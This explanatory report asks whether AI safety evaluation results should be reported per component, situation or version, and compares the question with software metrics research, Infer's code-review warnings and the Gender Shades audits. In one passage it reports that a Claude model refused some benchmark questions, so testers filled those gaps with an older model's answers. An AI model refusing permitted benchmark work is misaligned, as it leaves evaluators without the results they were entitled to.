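# Reporting AI safety results by part or for the whole system

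## What makes a safety result something a team can act on?

An AI safety evaluation is one or more tests of whether an AI system can or does behave harmfully. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies the release. Government institutes, academic researchers, and companies that build products on other firms' models also run them. All of these evaluators have to decide whether a published number should describe the whole system or a part of it. Software teams face a similar choice, and they often measure code one function at a time because a function is small enough for one developer to inspect and change. Whether AI evaluators should do the same depends largely on what people can do with the results.

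### From single answers to one score

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two kinds of safety evaluation. Model safety evaluations cover only a model's outputs, such as whether a chatbot can supply correct protocols for virology experiments. Contextual safety evaluations cover the effect on people or connected systems, for instance by comparing testers' performance on a task with and without the model. Both kinds measure stand-ins for harm. To assess the risk of a biological attack, for example, testers record whether the model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning of a hypothetical attack.

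A safety result starts with a set of graded items. An item might be one task in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or one customer-support conversation with a deployed system, an example used in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026). A person can grade the response, but automated evaluations often use another language model as the grader, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

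Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set out the arithmetic for a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium. Its prompts try to draw dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies out of a chatbot in twelve hazard areas, meaning categories of harm such as violent crime, privacy or self-harm. There are over 24,000 prompts, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. A group of language models labels each reply as violating the benchmark's rules or not. The score is then a simple rate:

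S = 100% × (violating replies ÷ all replies)

The same formula gives a score for one hazard area if the evaluators count only the replies to that area's prompts. The overall score pools all the replies, so it equals the average of the hazard scores, weighted by the number of prompts in each area. An area h with n of the N prompts and a score of S(h) contributes (n ÷ N) × S(h) to the overall score, so an area with few prompts has little effect on it, however badly the chatbot does there. Pooling is one roll-up rule, a rule for turning many results into one. Another is to take the worst hazard score.

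Ghosh and colleagues then convert the rates into grades. They divide a system's score by that of a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor", and only a system with at most 0.1% violating replies can get "Excellent". They publish one grade overall and one for each hazard area. The overall grade is for non-technical readers making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system. The hazard grades are for experts and developers who want to know where a system is weak.

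### Three ways to split a result

In a disaggregated evaluation, researchers report a separate figure for each reporting unit, which can be a part of the system, a situation of use, or a version. *Rigor in AI*, a 2025 paper on research standards, makes the usual argument for this approach, that aggregate figures can hide rare events and obscure where a system tends to fail.

Suppose a company sells a homework helper for teenagers that runs on a language model rented from a large AI developer. The company's classifier screens each request and blocks those that look harmful. A system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, sets the tone and the limits. The safety staff send the product 10,000 harmful requests, 100 of which get a harmful answer, and they report that it is "99% safe".

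The classifier team can't tell how well its classifier works from an overall score of 99% safe. To help the team, the staff would have to split the result by component, meaning a part that someone can change separately, and count what happens at each stage. Suppose the classifier blocks 8,000 of 10,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 1,900 of the remaining 2,000 and answers 100. The classifier then misses 20% of harmful requests and the model answers 5% of those it receives, so 1% of harmful requests are answered (0.20 × 0.05). If the two rates were swapped, the overall score would still be 99% safe but the model would be the weaker part, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from that score alone.

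Real products are layered in this way. OpenAI describes its safeguards against harmful use as a stack of trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection. The difference between a model and a product also affects capability tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when testers ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the questions that Fable 5 refused. The testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

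The homework company's product team writes the system prompt and designs the features, so it needs to know in which situations the model fails. A split by situation of use groups the items by topic of request, kind of user, or deployment context (the product, instructions and tools with which a model runs). Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests concern self-harm and account for 80 of the 100 harmful answers. The failure rate is then 16% for those requests and about 0.2% for the rest. The team can rewrite the instructions for conversations about self-harm or have a human counsellor take over those conversations. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also comments separately on agentic settings, where the model carries out tasks with tools, on difficult requests drawn from real use, and on users under 18.

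The chief executive has to decide whether to ship an update. A score of "99% safe" settles that only if the company set a pass mark beforehand, and even then a comparison with the last version may matter more. Suppose the last version gave 40 harmful answers to the same 10,000 requests, and the only change since is a friendlier system prompt. The update gives 100 harmful answers, two and a half times as many, although the score has fallen only from 99.6% to 99%. The chief executive now has a reason to hold the update, and the product team knows which change to examine. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons treats a tested system as untested if it has a new system prompt. System cards also commonly compare versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of user wellbeing and child safety, among other areas.

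Evaluators can combine these splits. OpenAI tested two models on attempts to talk them into forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This result compares two versions of one component on one kind of misuse. A team that trains refusals can use it directly, but it doesn't measure how many such requests get past all of OpenAI's safeguards together.

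### What has to come with the number

Splitting a result makes it more specific, but a specific number can still be useless. *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) proposes the term "actionability" for the degree to which a measure's results "enable informed action". The action might be to retrain a model, add a safeguard, cancel a launch or change a regulation. The paper lists the information that a measure of social bias in language technology should come with, and checks 146 papers that proposed such measures against that list.

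The reviewers first ask for a motivation, meaning the need that the measure meets. They found no clear motivation in 20% of the papers, or about 29. They also ask for the construct, which is the underlying thing the measure is meant to capture. For the homework helper, this would mean saying whether "safe" covers only dangerous instructions or also careless replies to a distressed teenager. In 25% of the papers, or about 37, the reviewers could not work out what "bias" meant.

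Readers also need to know the range of values a result can take and which value is ideal. The papers did better here, with 82% giving a range and 77% an ideal value. But only about a third of the papers with an ideal value discussed it, so a reader would often know that the target was zero but not what harm a score of 0.3 represented. The papers did worse on intended use, as 47% of them (about 69) never mentioned what the measure was for or under what conditions it would give meaningful results.

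The last item is reliability, which covers whether repeated measurements agree and how large the margin of error is. The paper reports in its text that 28 papers discuss reliability in any way, but one of its tables adds up to 59. Either way, most papers did not discuss it. This omission can badly mislead people. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, uses the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

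These percentages describe bias research up to early 2024 and may not hold for safety evaluations. The list itself seems to apply to both fields, since ISED asks safety evaluators for much the same information, including the purpose of the test, the context of use, the exact version and settings, and the uncertainty. The 2026 paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* similarly argues that researchers studying the inner workings of models should measure whether their insights lead to better decisions, and compare their methods with ordinary ones such as rewording the prompt.

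Delobelle and colleagues point out that what people can do with a result depends on their power. A developer can retrain the model, a company can delay its release, and a regulator can impose a fine or a ban, but a consumer can often do little except stop using the product. Their example is a system for screening job applicants that Amazon began to develop in 2014 and that ranked women below men. Amazon staff edited the programs in response to the results, and the company later disbanded the team and kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Applicants could have withdrawn and regulators could have stepped in, but neither group had the results.

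### Specific, owned and open to change

Delobelle and colleagues concede that a measure might satisfy their whole list and still produce results that nobody can act on, partly because the list concerns the measure, while action also depends on the organisation that receives the result. People often treat three separate conditions for action as one. The result must be specific enough to identify a unit. The unit must have an owner, a person or team with the knowledge and authority to change it. And the owner must be able to make the change in practice.

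Interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) show each condition not being met. Of the 19 interviewed practitioners who build products on language models, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Many complained that the results weren't specific enough. One described ending up with "a 4.6 out of ten" and no idea of the cause. Another team heard from a tester that its chatbot was patronising, which was useful, but the team still didn't know whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. The practitioners had expected something like software testing, where a low score shows which component needs fixing.

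In another case, nobody had taken on the job of responding to the result. One practitioner's team measured groundedness, which is whether a chatbot's answers rest on the documents it has retrieved. The practitioner asked what would happen if the score came back at 0.5, and whether the company would pull the product. The developers did not want to answer the first question, and nobody answered the second. An AI engineer kept pushing for a plan, but the best reply the practitioner got was a promise to "monitor for trends". A finer score would hardly have helped while nobody was responsible for acting on it.

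Even a willing owner may be unable to fix the problem. Most of the interviewees used other companies' models and could not retrain them. Likewise, if the homework company's staff trace the problem to the rented model, they can adjust the system prompt, strengthen their classifier or look for another supplier, but they cannot repair the model. One interviewee also said that when problems surface late in development, teams launch anyway and promise to deal with them afterwards.

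The interviews covered only nineteen people, recruited largely through professional networks, so they can't establish how common each failure is. The interviewees also talked more about product quality in general than about safety. Still, the interviews show that a result can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. In one case, all the conditions were met. A practitioner tied every test to a written product requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement had broken and the team could intervene immediately. These results were organized by requirement rather than by system component.

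The smallest unit is not always the most useful. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose collecting reports from members of the public who think an AI system has treated them badly. They argue that single reports reveal new problems, but that combining reports is what informs action. One complaint about the homework helper might prompt an engineer to look at a transcript, but persuading a chief executive to withdraw the product would take many. The chief executive owns that decision, and the unit it concerns is the whole product.

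The case for reporting AI safety by part depends on whether the system has parts that meet three conditions, as a function in ordinary software is supposed to: evaluators can trace a harmful output to the part, someone is responsible for it, and that person has the means to fix it. Where no such part exists, or where the decision concerns the whole product, a finer breakdown may only add numbers that no one can act on.

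## Why do software teams measure single functions?

A function is a named piece of code that does one job, such as checking a password. Java programmers call functions "methods". They group methods into classes, usually keep each class in its own file, and collect related files into packages. A function comes close to meeting all three conditions for action. A bug fix changes particular functions, so the team can see where the fault was. The project's records show who has edited those functions. And a programmer can rewrite a function, whereas the homework company can't retrain its rented model.

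Software teams have measured functions since the 1970s, mostly to predict which ones will cause problems. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence that these measurements work is weaker than it first appeared.

### Counting the paths through a function

In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) proposed cyclomatic complexity, the best-known measure of a single function. McCabe wanted a way to divide programs into pieces that people could test and maintain. Some companies limited the length of each piece, to 50 lines at IBM and two pages at the engineering firm TRW. McCabe objected that 50 lines could consist of 25 if-statements in a row. Each one doubles the number of possible routes through the program, giving 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million. Testers would only try a small fraction of them.

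McCabe therefore counted decisions instead of lines. The first step is to draw the function as a graph, with a node for each block of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible move from one block to another. The complexity is then

v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n is the number of nodes, and p is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. The result is the number of independent paths, meaning a basic set of routes from which one can build all the others by combining them. The program with 25 if-statements has a complexity of 26, so a tester could cover a basic set with 26 tests.

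Suppose the homework company has a short function that decides what to do with each request:

```
function route(request, user):
    if request.risk > 0.9:
        return "block"
    if user.age < 18 and request.topic == "self-harm":
        return "counsellor"
    return "answer"
```

The graph has seven nodes: three conditions (the risk, the age and the topic), three return statements and a shared exit. Two edges leave each condition, one for yes and one for no, and one edge leads from each return statement to the exit, for a total of nine. The complexity is 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. McCabe's shortcut is to count the conditions and add one. The line with "and" counts as two conditions because a programmer could write it as one if-statement inside another, so the total is three and the complexity is again 4. A tester needs a risky request, a safe request from an adult, a safe request from a teenager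 about algebra, and a request from a teenager about self-harm that scores below the risk limit.

McCabe advised programmers to keep each function to a complexity of 10 or less, and called this limit "reasonable, but not magical". Anyone who exceeded it had to split the function or rewrite it. The one exception was a long list of alternative cases, where each case adds one to the count but the code stays easy to follow. McCabe also tried the measure on 24 subroutines from a graphics system, ten of which had complexities between 16 and 64. The project's staff had chosen the 24 because they were troublesome, and the staff's ranking by reliability closely matched the ranking by complexity. This match is encouraging, but it relies on one team's judgement of code the team already distrusted.

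Half a century later, developers rarely use such numbers to decide whether to rewrite code, according to *Making Software Metrics Useful* (Tempero and Ralph, 2026). Tempero and Ralph argue that the number of independent paths is at most one aspect of complexity, and that it is easy to find two functions where the one with the higher count looks simpler. McCabe's long list of cases is probably an example. They would still keep the count alongside other indicators, such as how deeply the conditions are nested.

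### Why not whole files or single lines?

In *Impact of Methodological Choices on the Analysis of Code Metrics and Maintenance*, Ahmad, Chowdhury and Holmes (2024) collected the histories of 1,598,592 Java methods from 53 open-source projects. They chose methods over classes partly because a class often has more than 500 or 1,000 lines and sometimes more than 5,000. A developer who knows only that a class contains a bug still has to read a lot of code, most of it free of bugs. In *Method-Level Bug Prediction*, Chowdhury, Uddin and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that only about 17% of the methods in a bug-prone file are related to bugs.

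Although the same reasoning favours measuring single lines, researchers can't reliably follow lines through many versions, which they have to do to learn which code tends to break. Many lines look alike by chance, so a program that matches old lines to new ones often pairs the wrong ones. A method is usually distinctive enough to recognise after an edit and short enough to read.

Hata, Mizuno and Kikuno (2012), in *Bug Prediction Based on Fine-Grained Module Histories*, estimated how much reading the smaller unit saves. They trained a machine-learning model on the history of each unit in eight open-source Java projects, including how often developers had changed it, how many people had worked on it and how many bugs they had fixed in it. The model ranked the units by how likely they were to contain a bug. The researchers then assumed that inspectors would read from the top of the ranking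 and stop after 20% of the code. They did this separately for packages, files and methods, and repeated each test 1,000 times. The table gives the median percentage of bugs that the inspectors would have found, starting with the project in which methods had the largest lead over files.

| Project | Ranking methods | Ranking files | Ranking packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xpand | 51.9 | 12.9 | 35.2 |
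| OpenJPA | 45.1 | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| ECF | 69.2 | 42.3 | 19.1 |
| Cassandra | 46.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| WTP Incubator | 61.0 | 37.4 | 29.4 |
| Ant | 44.9 | 25.3 | 13.3 |
| Wicket | 82.3 | 65.9 | 60.9 |
| Lucene/Solr | 59.3 | 52.5 | 17.2 |

Methods did better than files in every project, by between 7 percentage points (Lucene/Solr) and 39 (Xpand). This is because the median buggy file had 8 to 22 methods, depending on the project, and only one or two of them were faulty. An inspector with a list of files therefore spends most of the time on sound code.

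Hata and colleagues assumed that the effort of inspecting code depends only on the number of lines. They concede that this may not hold for methods, since a short method that calls many others can take longer to check than a long one that stands alone. They also found that a method's earlier bugs don't predict its later ones well. In the Ant project, the correlation between the two was 0.57 for packages, 0.33 for files and 0.10 for methods. Correlations were generally lower for methods because so few methods are buggy, but the researchers also concluded that methods don't tend to have bugs repeatedly. A team can usually identify troublesome packages from their bug history, but that history is much less useful for any single function.

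### Does it matter who owns the code?

A smaller unit may also be easier to assign to someone. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) studied code ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Its units were binaries, the large compiled files from which Windows is built. It measured ownership of each binary by the top developer's share of the changes, and counted anyone who had made less than 5% of them as a minor contributor. Both the top developer's share and the number of minor contributors were related to faults before release and failures afterwards. Binaries with many minor contributors were more likely to be defective.

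Three other Microsoft researchers thought product teams could do little with this result. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, point out that a binary can contain hundreds of source files, each with one clear owner, and still appear to have no owner. A team also can't split up a binary just to give it an owner, because that would break the system's design. The researchers therefore repeated the study on source files and directories (folders) in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. Because few people work on any one file, the researchers raised the threshold for a major contributor from 5% of the changes to 50%.

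They then trained a model to pick out the defective files from ownership measures alone. Of the files it flagged, 74% had needed a bug fix, but it flagged only 38% of all the files that had needed one. For directories the figures were 76% and 60%. So files were more useful to developers but harder to classify, partly because most files have no bugs, which leaves a model few defective examples to learn from. The researchers tested the model on a random third of the files or directories from the same release, so these figures don't show how well it would predict defects in the next one.

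Ownership seems to matter less in open-source projects, where volunteers come and go. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault and colleagues, 2014) found a significant correlation between ownership and quality in, at best, fewer than half of the seven projects it examined. Greiler and colleagues reply that this study kept the 5% threshold, which makes little sense for a file that only a few people have edited. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), an earlier report from the Windows team, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, found the link in two open-source programs, Eclipse and Firefox, as well as in Vista, but its strength varied.

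None of these studies shows that giving code an owner prevents bugs. Difficult code might have more bugs and also need more people to work on it. Greiler and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this problem, in which bug fixes themselves bring in extra contributors, by leaving those fixes out of their count of changes. They got much the same results when they included them. Still, having somebody who knows the code may be enough to act on a result, and a developer who made most of the changes to a file presumably knows it.

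### A test that used the future

Giger and colleagues, like Hata and colleagues, reported good results for methods in 2012. Giger's models seemed to identify buggy methods with 84% precision (the share of flagged methods that were buggy) and 88% recall (the share of buggy methods that the models found). *On the Performance of Method-Level Bug Prediction* (Pascarella, Palomba and Bacchelli, 2020) repeated Giger's study on 13 Java systems, first with the original kind of test and then with a more realistic one.

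The original test was ten-fold cross-validation, a standard procedure in which researchers divide the methods at random into ten groups, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested it on every group. This procedure ignores time. Giger and colleagues had also counted each method's changes and bugs over the same period. Every bug fix is a change, so an unchanged method could not count as buggy. The model could learn this rule and do well in the test, but a developer who wants to know where the next bug will appear doesn't yet know which methods people will change.

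In the realistic test, Pascarella and colleagues trained each model on one release and tested it on the next. They scored the models by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen buggy method above a randomly chosen bug-free one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Their best model scored 0.86 under cross-validation and 0.52 in the realistic test. Its precision fell less, from 0.86 to 0.72, but precision depends on the cutoff for calling a method buggy. The model's ranking in the realistic test was barely better than chance, so it would be little help to a team deciding which methods to check first.

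The researchers tried to improve the models by adding measures of how readable the code was and how well its comments matched it, signs of poor design such as very long methods, and facts about the developers, including code ownership. None of these additions helped much.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the data explained the poor results. Pascarella and colleagues had used only one dataset, their own, and had trained each model only on the project's own past. Chowdhury and colleagues used three public datasets and tried training on other projects, on the project's own past, and on both together. The results were still poor. In one dataset, precision had been about 0.65 under cross-validation, but for 80% of the projects it was no higher than about 0.37 when the model was trained only on other projects. In a second dataset, it fell from about 0.7 to about 0.13, so roughly seven of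 every eight warnings would have been false. The third dataset gave better results, but its makers had counted changes over each method's whole lifetime, so it too contained information from the future.

Despite the negative result, Chowdhury and colleagues say future models could do better, and they suggest four improvements. Researchers could take account of a method's age, since methods become less likely to have bugs as they get older. They could train on a few similar projects instead of many different ones, and build separate models for short and long methods. They could also label the bugs more accurately. Researchers usually look for words such as "issue" in a developer's description of a change, then mark every method in that change as buggy. But developers often combine a bug fix with unrelated edits. Tracing a bug to its source is also inexact, even in ordinary software. In one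 study that Chowdhury and colleagues cite, the best technique for finding the change that had introduced a bug was right only 70% of the time.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Hata and colleagues, who measured each method's history only up to a given release and so didn't count later repairs as changes. But they also used cross-validation, and their model learned from bugs reported after the release, which nobody could have known about at the time. Their percentages are therefore probably too high. The comparison with files is harder to judge, because Pascarella and colleagues tested only methods, and predictions for files might have been just as bad.

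The finding that a buggy file usually has only one or two faulty methods still holds, because it comes from counting known bugs rather than predicting new ones. Knowing which function contains a bug helps a developer a lot in looking for it. There is much less reason to believe that a score for each function can be used to predict where the next bug will be.

### What happens when the counts are added up

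Most measures of code largely track its size. A long function usually has more decisions than a short one, uses more variables and calls more functions. Ahmad and colleagues cite research which found that every other measure was useless for predicting maintenance work once the researchers accounted for size. Chowdhury and colleagues respond that this is true of files and classes but not of methods.

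The levels differ because of how cyclomatic complexity is counted. Even a function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and McCabe showed that the total for several functions is the sum of their complexities. A file with 40 three-line functions that only look up a value has 120 lines and a total complexity of 40. A file with a single 60-line function with 24 decisions has a complexity of 25. The first file has the higher total even though it contains no decisions. Across many files, having more functions raises both the line count and the total complexity, so the two rise together.

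Abou Assi (2015), in *Investigating the Impact of Metric Aggregation Techniques on Defect Prediction*, measured this effect in 12 releases of three Java programs. Summing the complexities of all the methods in a file raised their correlation with the number of lines by 14% on average, while averaging them raised it by 4% and taking the median lowered it by 5%. The sums were still the best predictors of defects in a file, which makes sense, since a file with more code has more places for a bug. So the measure that best predicts how many bugs a file has may be of little use for finding them. The study used cross-validation, so the predictions might do worse in a test on later releases.

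A function's size also changes over time. Ahmad and colleagues describe a method called processFiltered, which developers revised 73 times and which was involved in seven bug fixes. It began with 31 lines, grew to 108 and ended with 22. Someone looking only at the latest version would see a short, harmless method. A figure for a function therefore needs a version attached, as an AI system's score does.

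### What a code scanner reports

SonarQube, a popular program that scans source code for problems, doesn't store metrics for individual functions. In 2026 a user complained about this on its community forum, in a thread called *Function-level metrics*. The user's customer wanted the complexity of each function, and the user thought the total for a module was of no interest. A member of staff replied that "we simply don't track any metric at the method/function level". SonarQube calculates a function's complexity only when the relevant rule is switched on, and only to decide whether to issue a warning about that function. The staff member added that complexity generally correlates with lines of code, and guessed that this was partly because every method adds 1 to the complexity count.

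None of the user's functions exceeded the limit, so SonarQube reported nothing about them. That is probably enough for a developer who needs a list of things to fix, but it was not enough for a customer who wanted evidence about the functions that had passed, or for anyone who wants to see whether a function is approaching the limit. SciTools, which sells a rival program, offers complexity measures for individual functions and also as a sum, maximum or average for a class, file or whole project.

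Software teams only partly report results by function. SonarQube measures functions but reports only the ones that break a rule, much as McCabe asked programmers to act only when a function's complexity went over 10. Facebook's Infer, which looks for bugs in code, also produces individual warnings rather than a score for every function. These tools show a developer where to look and why, and leave out the hundreds of figures that call for no action.

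### Rating a system by its risky code

Managers can't do much with a list of warnings when they have to decide whether to keep or replace a system. The Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy that advises on such decisions, used to rely on the Maintainability Index, a formula that combines average complexity, average length and other measures into a single number. *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser, 2007) sets out several complaints the consultants had about it after four years. When a system got a low score, nobody could tell why or what to do about it, and developers dismissed a number they felt unable to influence.

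They were especially critical of averages. Most functions are trivial and a few are extremely complex, so the average is nearly always low. In the example of the two files, the 41 functions have an average complexity of 1.6, and a reader can't tell from that number that one of them has 24 decisions. Sums were no better, because they mostly reflected the system's size.

Heitlager and colleagues instead ask how much of the code is in risky functions. They first calculate the complexity of each function and place it in one of four bands, which they took from the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre. A complexity of up to 10 is low risk, 11 to 20 is moderate, 21 to 50 is high, and anything above 50 is very high. Then they add up the lines of code in each band and divide by the total. A system gets the best rating for which it stays within all three limits:

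| Rating | Most code allowed at moderate risk | Most allowed at high risk | Most allowed at very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| + | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| o | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| − | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| −− | no limit | no limit | no limit |

In one of their examples, 78% of the code is at low risk, 13% at moderate, 7% at high and 2% at very high. The 13% at moderate risk is within the limit for the top rating, "++". The 7% at high risk rules out "++" and "+" but is within the limit for "o". The 2% at very high risk rules out "o", which allows none, so the system gets a "−". In their other example, 16% of the code is at high risk and 11% at very high risk. Both figures are over the limits for "−", so the rating is "−−".

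Developers can trace the rating back to the functions that lowered it. The 200 lines at very high risk might belong to a single function. If the team splits it into simple ones, the system's rating rises to "o". If it then does the same with 200 of the 700 lines at high risk, the rating rises to "+". After the first change, an average would barely move and a sum would get worse. For example, splitting the earlier function with 24 decisions into three functions with eight decisions each gives each one a complexity of 9, so the total rises from 25 to 27 even though every function is now within McCabe's limit.

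That example also shows how a team could game the rating. Splitting a function leaves the code with as many decisions as before, and a careless split may only make it harder to follow. Heitlager and colleagues noticed a similar problem with tests. When developers know that someone is measuring how much of their code the tests run, they may write tests that run the code without checking the result.

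The consultants based the limits on experience. As they assessed more systems, they found that the limits sorted the systems into groups that matched expert opinion, but they present no evidence that systems with better ratings have fewer bugs. They called the model preliminary, though the firm still uses a more mature and calibrated version, according to Bruntink (2024) in *SIG Research Review*.

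Besides complexity, the model rates the size of the system, how much code is duplicated, the length of the functions and how well the tests cover them. Heitlager and colleagues average the relevant ratings to judge, for instance, how easy a system is to test. They could average again to get a single grade, but see little value in it. One of their examples would get a "−" overall, which would hide its "++" for small size and "−−" for complexity. AI evaluators have to weigh the same loss of detail when they choose how to combine results.

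This approach depends on having a suitable unit, meaning the smallest piece of code that someone can run and test on its own. The unit is a method in Java and a function in C. In COBOL, an old language that many business systems still use, it is an entire program. Programmers divide COBOL programs into sections and paragraphs, but these are little more than labels, and nobody can test one without running the rest.

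## Do problems get fixed more often when the people responsible are told?

Developers often ignore warnings about their code, even precise ones. When Facebook first gave its Android developers warnings from Infer, its bug-finding program, they fixed almost none of the problems. They fixed most of them when Facebook showed the warnings at a different point in their work. AI developers have also improved particular parts and behaviours after someone measured them separately, although it's harder to show that the measuring caused the improvement. In some cases the measured score improved but the wider problem remained.

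### The same analysis at two different times

Infer examines code without running it and looks for faults such as a missing value that would crash an app. At first, Facebook ran it every night on all of its Android code. The Infer team read through the resulting list of problems and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to solve them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, but developers fixed almost none of the reported problems.

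The team then moved Infer to code review, where colleagues read a developer's change before it joins the main code. Infer analyzed each change, usually within 15 to 20 minutes, and its warnings appeared as comments next to those of the human reviewers. By default, the warnings covered only problems that the change had introduced. The fix rate rose to more than 70%, although the analysis and the share of false warnings stayed the same.

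The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two explanations. The first was the effort of switching between tasks. A developer who gets a warning about unrelated code has to set aside the current problem and work out how that code behaves. During a review, the developer already has the right code in mind. Warnings also need to arrive quickly, because an hour later the developer may have moved on.

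The other explanation was relevance. The right person to fix an old problem is hard to find. Whoever caused it may have left the company, and others who know the code may be busy with unrelated work. Even a file's owner, as the ownership studies define the term, may have last worked on it years ago. A comment on a new change goes to the developer who just wrote the code, who is probably the right person.

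The nightly warnings seemed to meet all three conditions for action, since each one described a specific problem and went to a particular developer who could edit the code. This was still not enough, because the warnings arrived when the developers were working on something else.

The successful version also reported on changes rather than on functions. In 2017 the team looked at bug fixes in several categories. In some categories, including security faults, more than half the fixes were for bugs that involved more than one function. A tool that checked each function separately would have missed those bugs.

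The evidence comes from one company, whose staff were describing their own tool, and nobody assigned warnings at random to the nightly list or to code review. Luck can't explain such a large difference, even with only 20 to 30 nightly warnings, but the two sets of warnings were not alike. The nightly list covered old problems in an app that millions of people were already using, and a bug that has caused no obvious trouble is easy to put off. A new change is easier to fix because the developer is still working on it, and reviewers can see whether the developer has ignored a comment. The rise to 70% probably reflects these differences as well as the timing.

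The fix rate is also an imperfect measure of a warning's value. Facebook later added warnings about faults that arise when two parts of a program use the same data at once. Developers fixed only about half of the reported faults, but said they appreciated the warnings because such faults are hard to track down.

Google arrived at much the same arrangement after several failed attempts to get its developers to use such tools. It shows warnings during code review and mostly limits them to code the developer has just edited, partly because fixing old code that works can introduce a new bug. Google also found repeatedly that developers ignore warnings from the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. Each compiler check now either stops the code from compiling or is moved to code review.

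Google counts a warning from its code checks as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct. One check found real mistakes in the use of a Java function, but developers complained every week that it was wrong. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the message to explain which placeholder the function accepts. Just under 5% of all warnings are now effective false positives. The figure is low partly because the team disables checks that attract too many complaints and don't improve.

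Long lists of old problems can still be useful to people whose job is to read them. Facebook has a second program, Zoncolan, which looks for security and privacy faults in the code of its website. Zoncolan sends the clearest warnings about a new change to the change's author and less certain ones to the security engineer on duty. The remaining warnings appear in a full list, which security engineers search and sort. Over six months, the checks on new changes prevented 211 severe problems, and security engineers found another 122 using the full list. A safety team at an AI company might similarly make good use of a quarterly report that the product engineers would ignore.

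The nearest equivalent to code review for the product engineers would be a safety test that runs whenever someone edits the system prompt or retrains a classifier. But there don't seem to be fix rates like Facebook's for AI safety results, so the evidence comes from cases in which someone measured one part or behaviour and it later improved.

### Naming the companies

In an early case, a May 2017 audit called Gender Shades tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The auditors used photographs balanced by gender and skin type, and reported separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later.

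In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the overall error rates and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, in percentage points.

| Company | Overall error in 2017 | Overall error in 2018 | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
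|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

In 2018 every program made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. For the three companies in the first audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while the rate for lighter-skinned men had fallen by at most 0.3. This suggests that the companies worked on the weakness the auditors had reported, although they had hardly any room to improve on lighter-skinned men.

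The audit may not have caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Buolamwini also co-wrote the first audit, so she was partly assessing the effect of her own work. Still, IBM released its new version after 66 days and the other two audited companies released theirs after about 190. Both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

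The *New York Times* also covered the results, and the auditors had named three competitors together, so each company had a reason not to be the last to respond. The case is therefore better evidence for publishing split results under a company's name than for sending them privately to the engineers responsible.

The measured error rate also depended on who ran the test. IBM tested its new version on its own copy of the photograph set and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas the outside repeat test found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence.

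### One classifier and one kind of error

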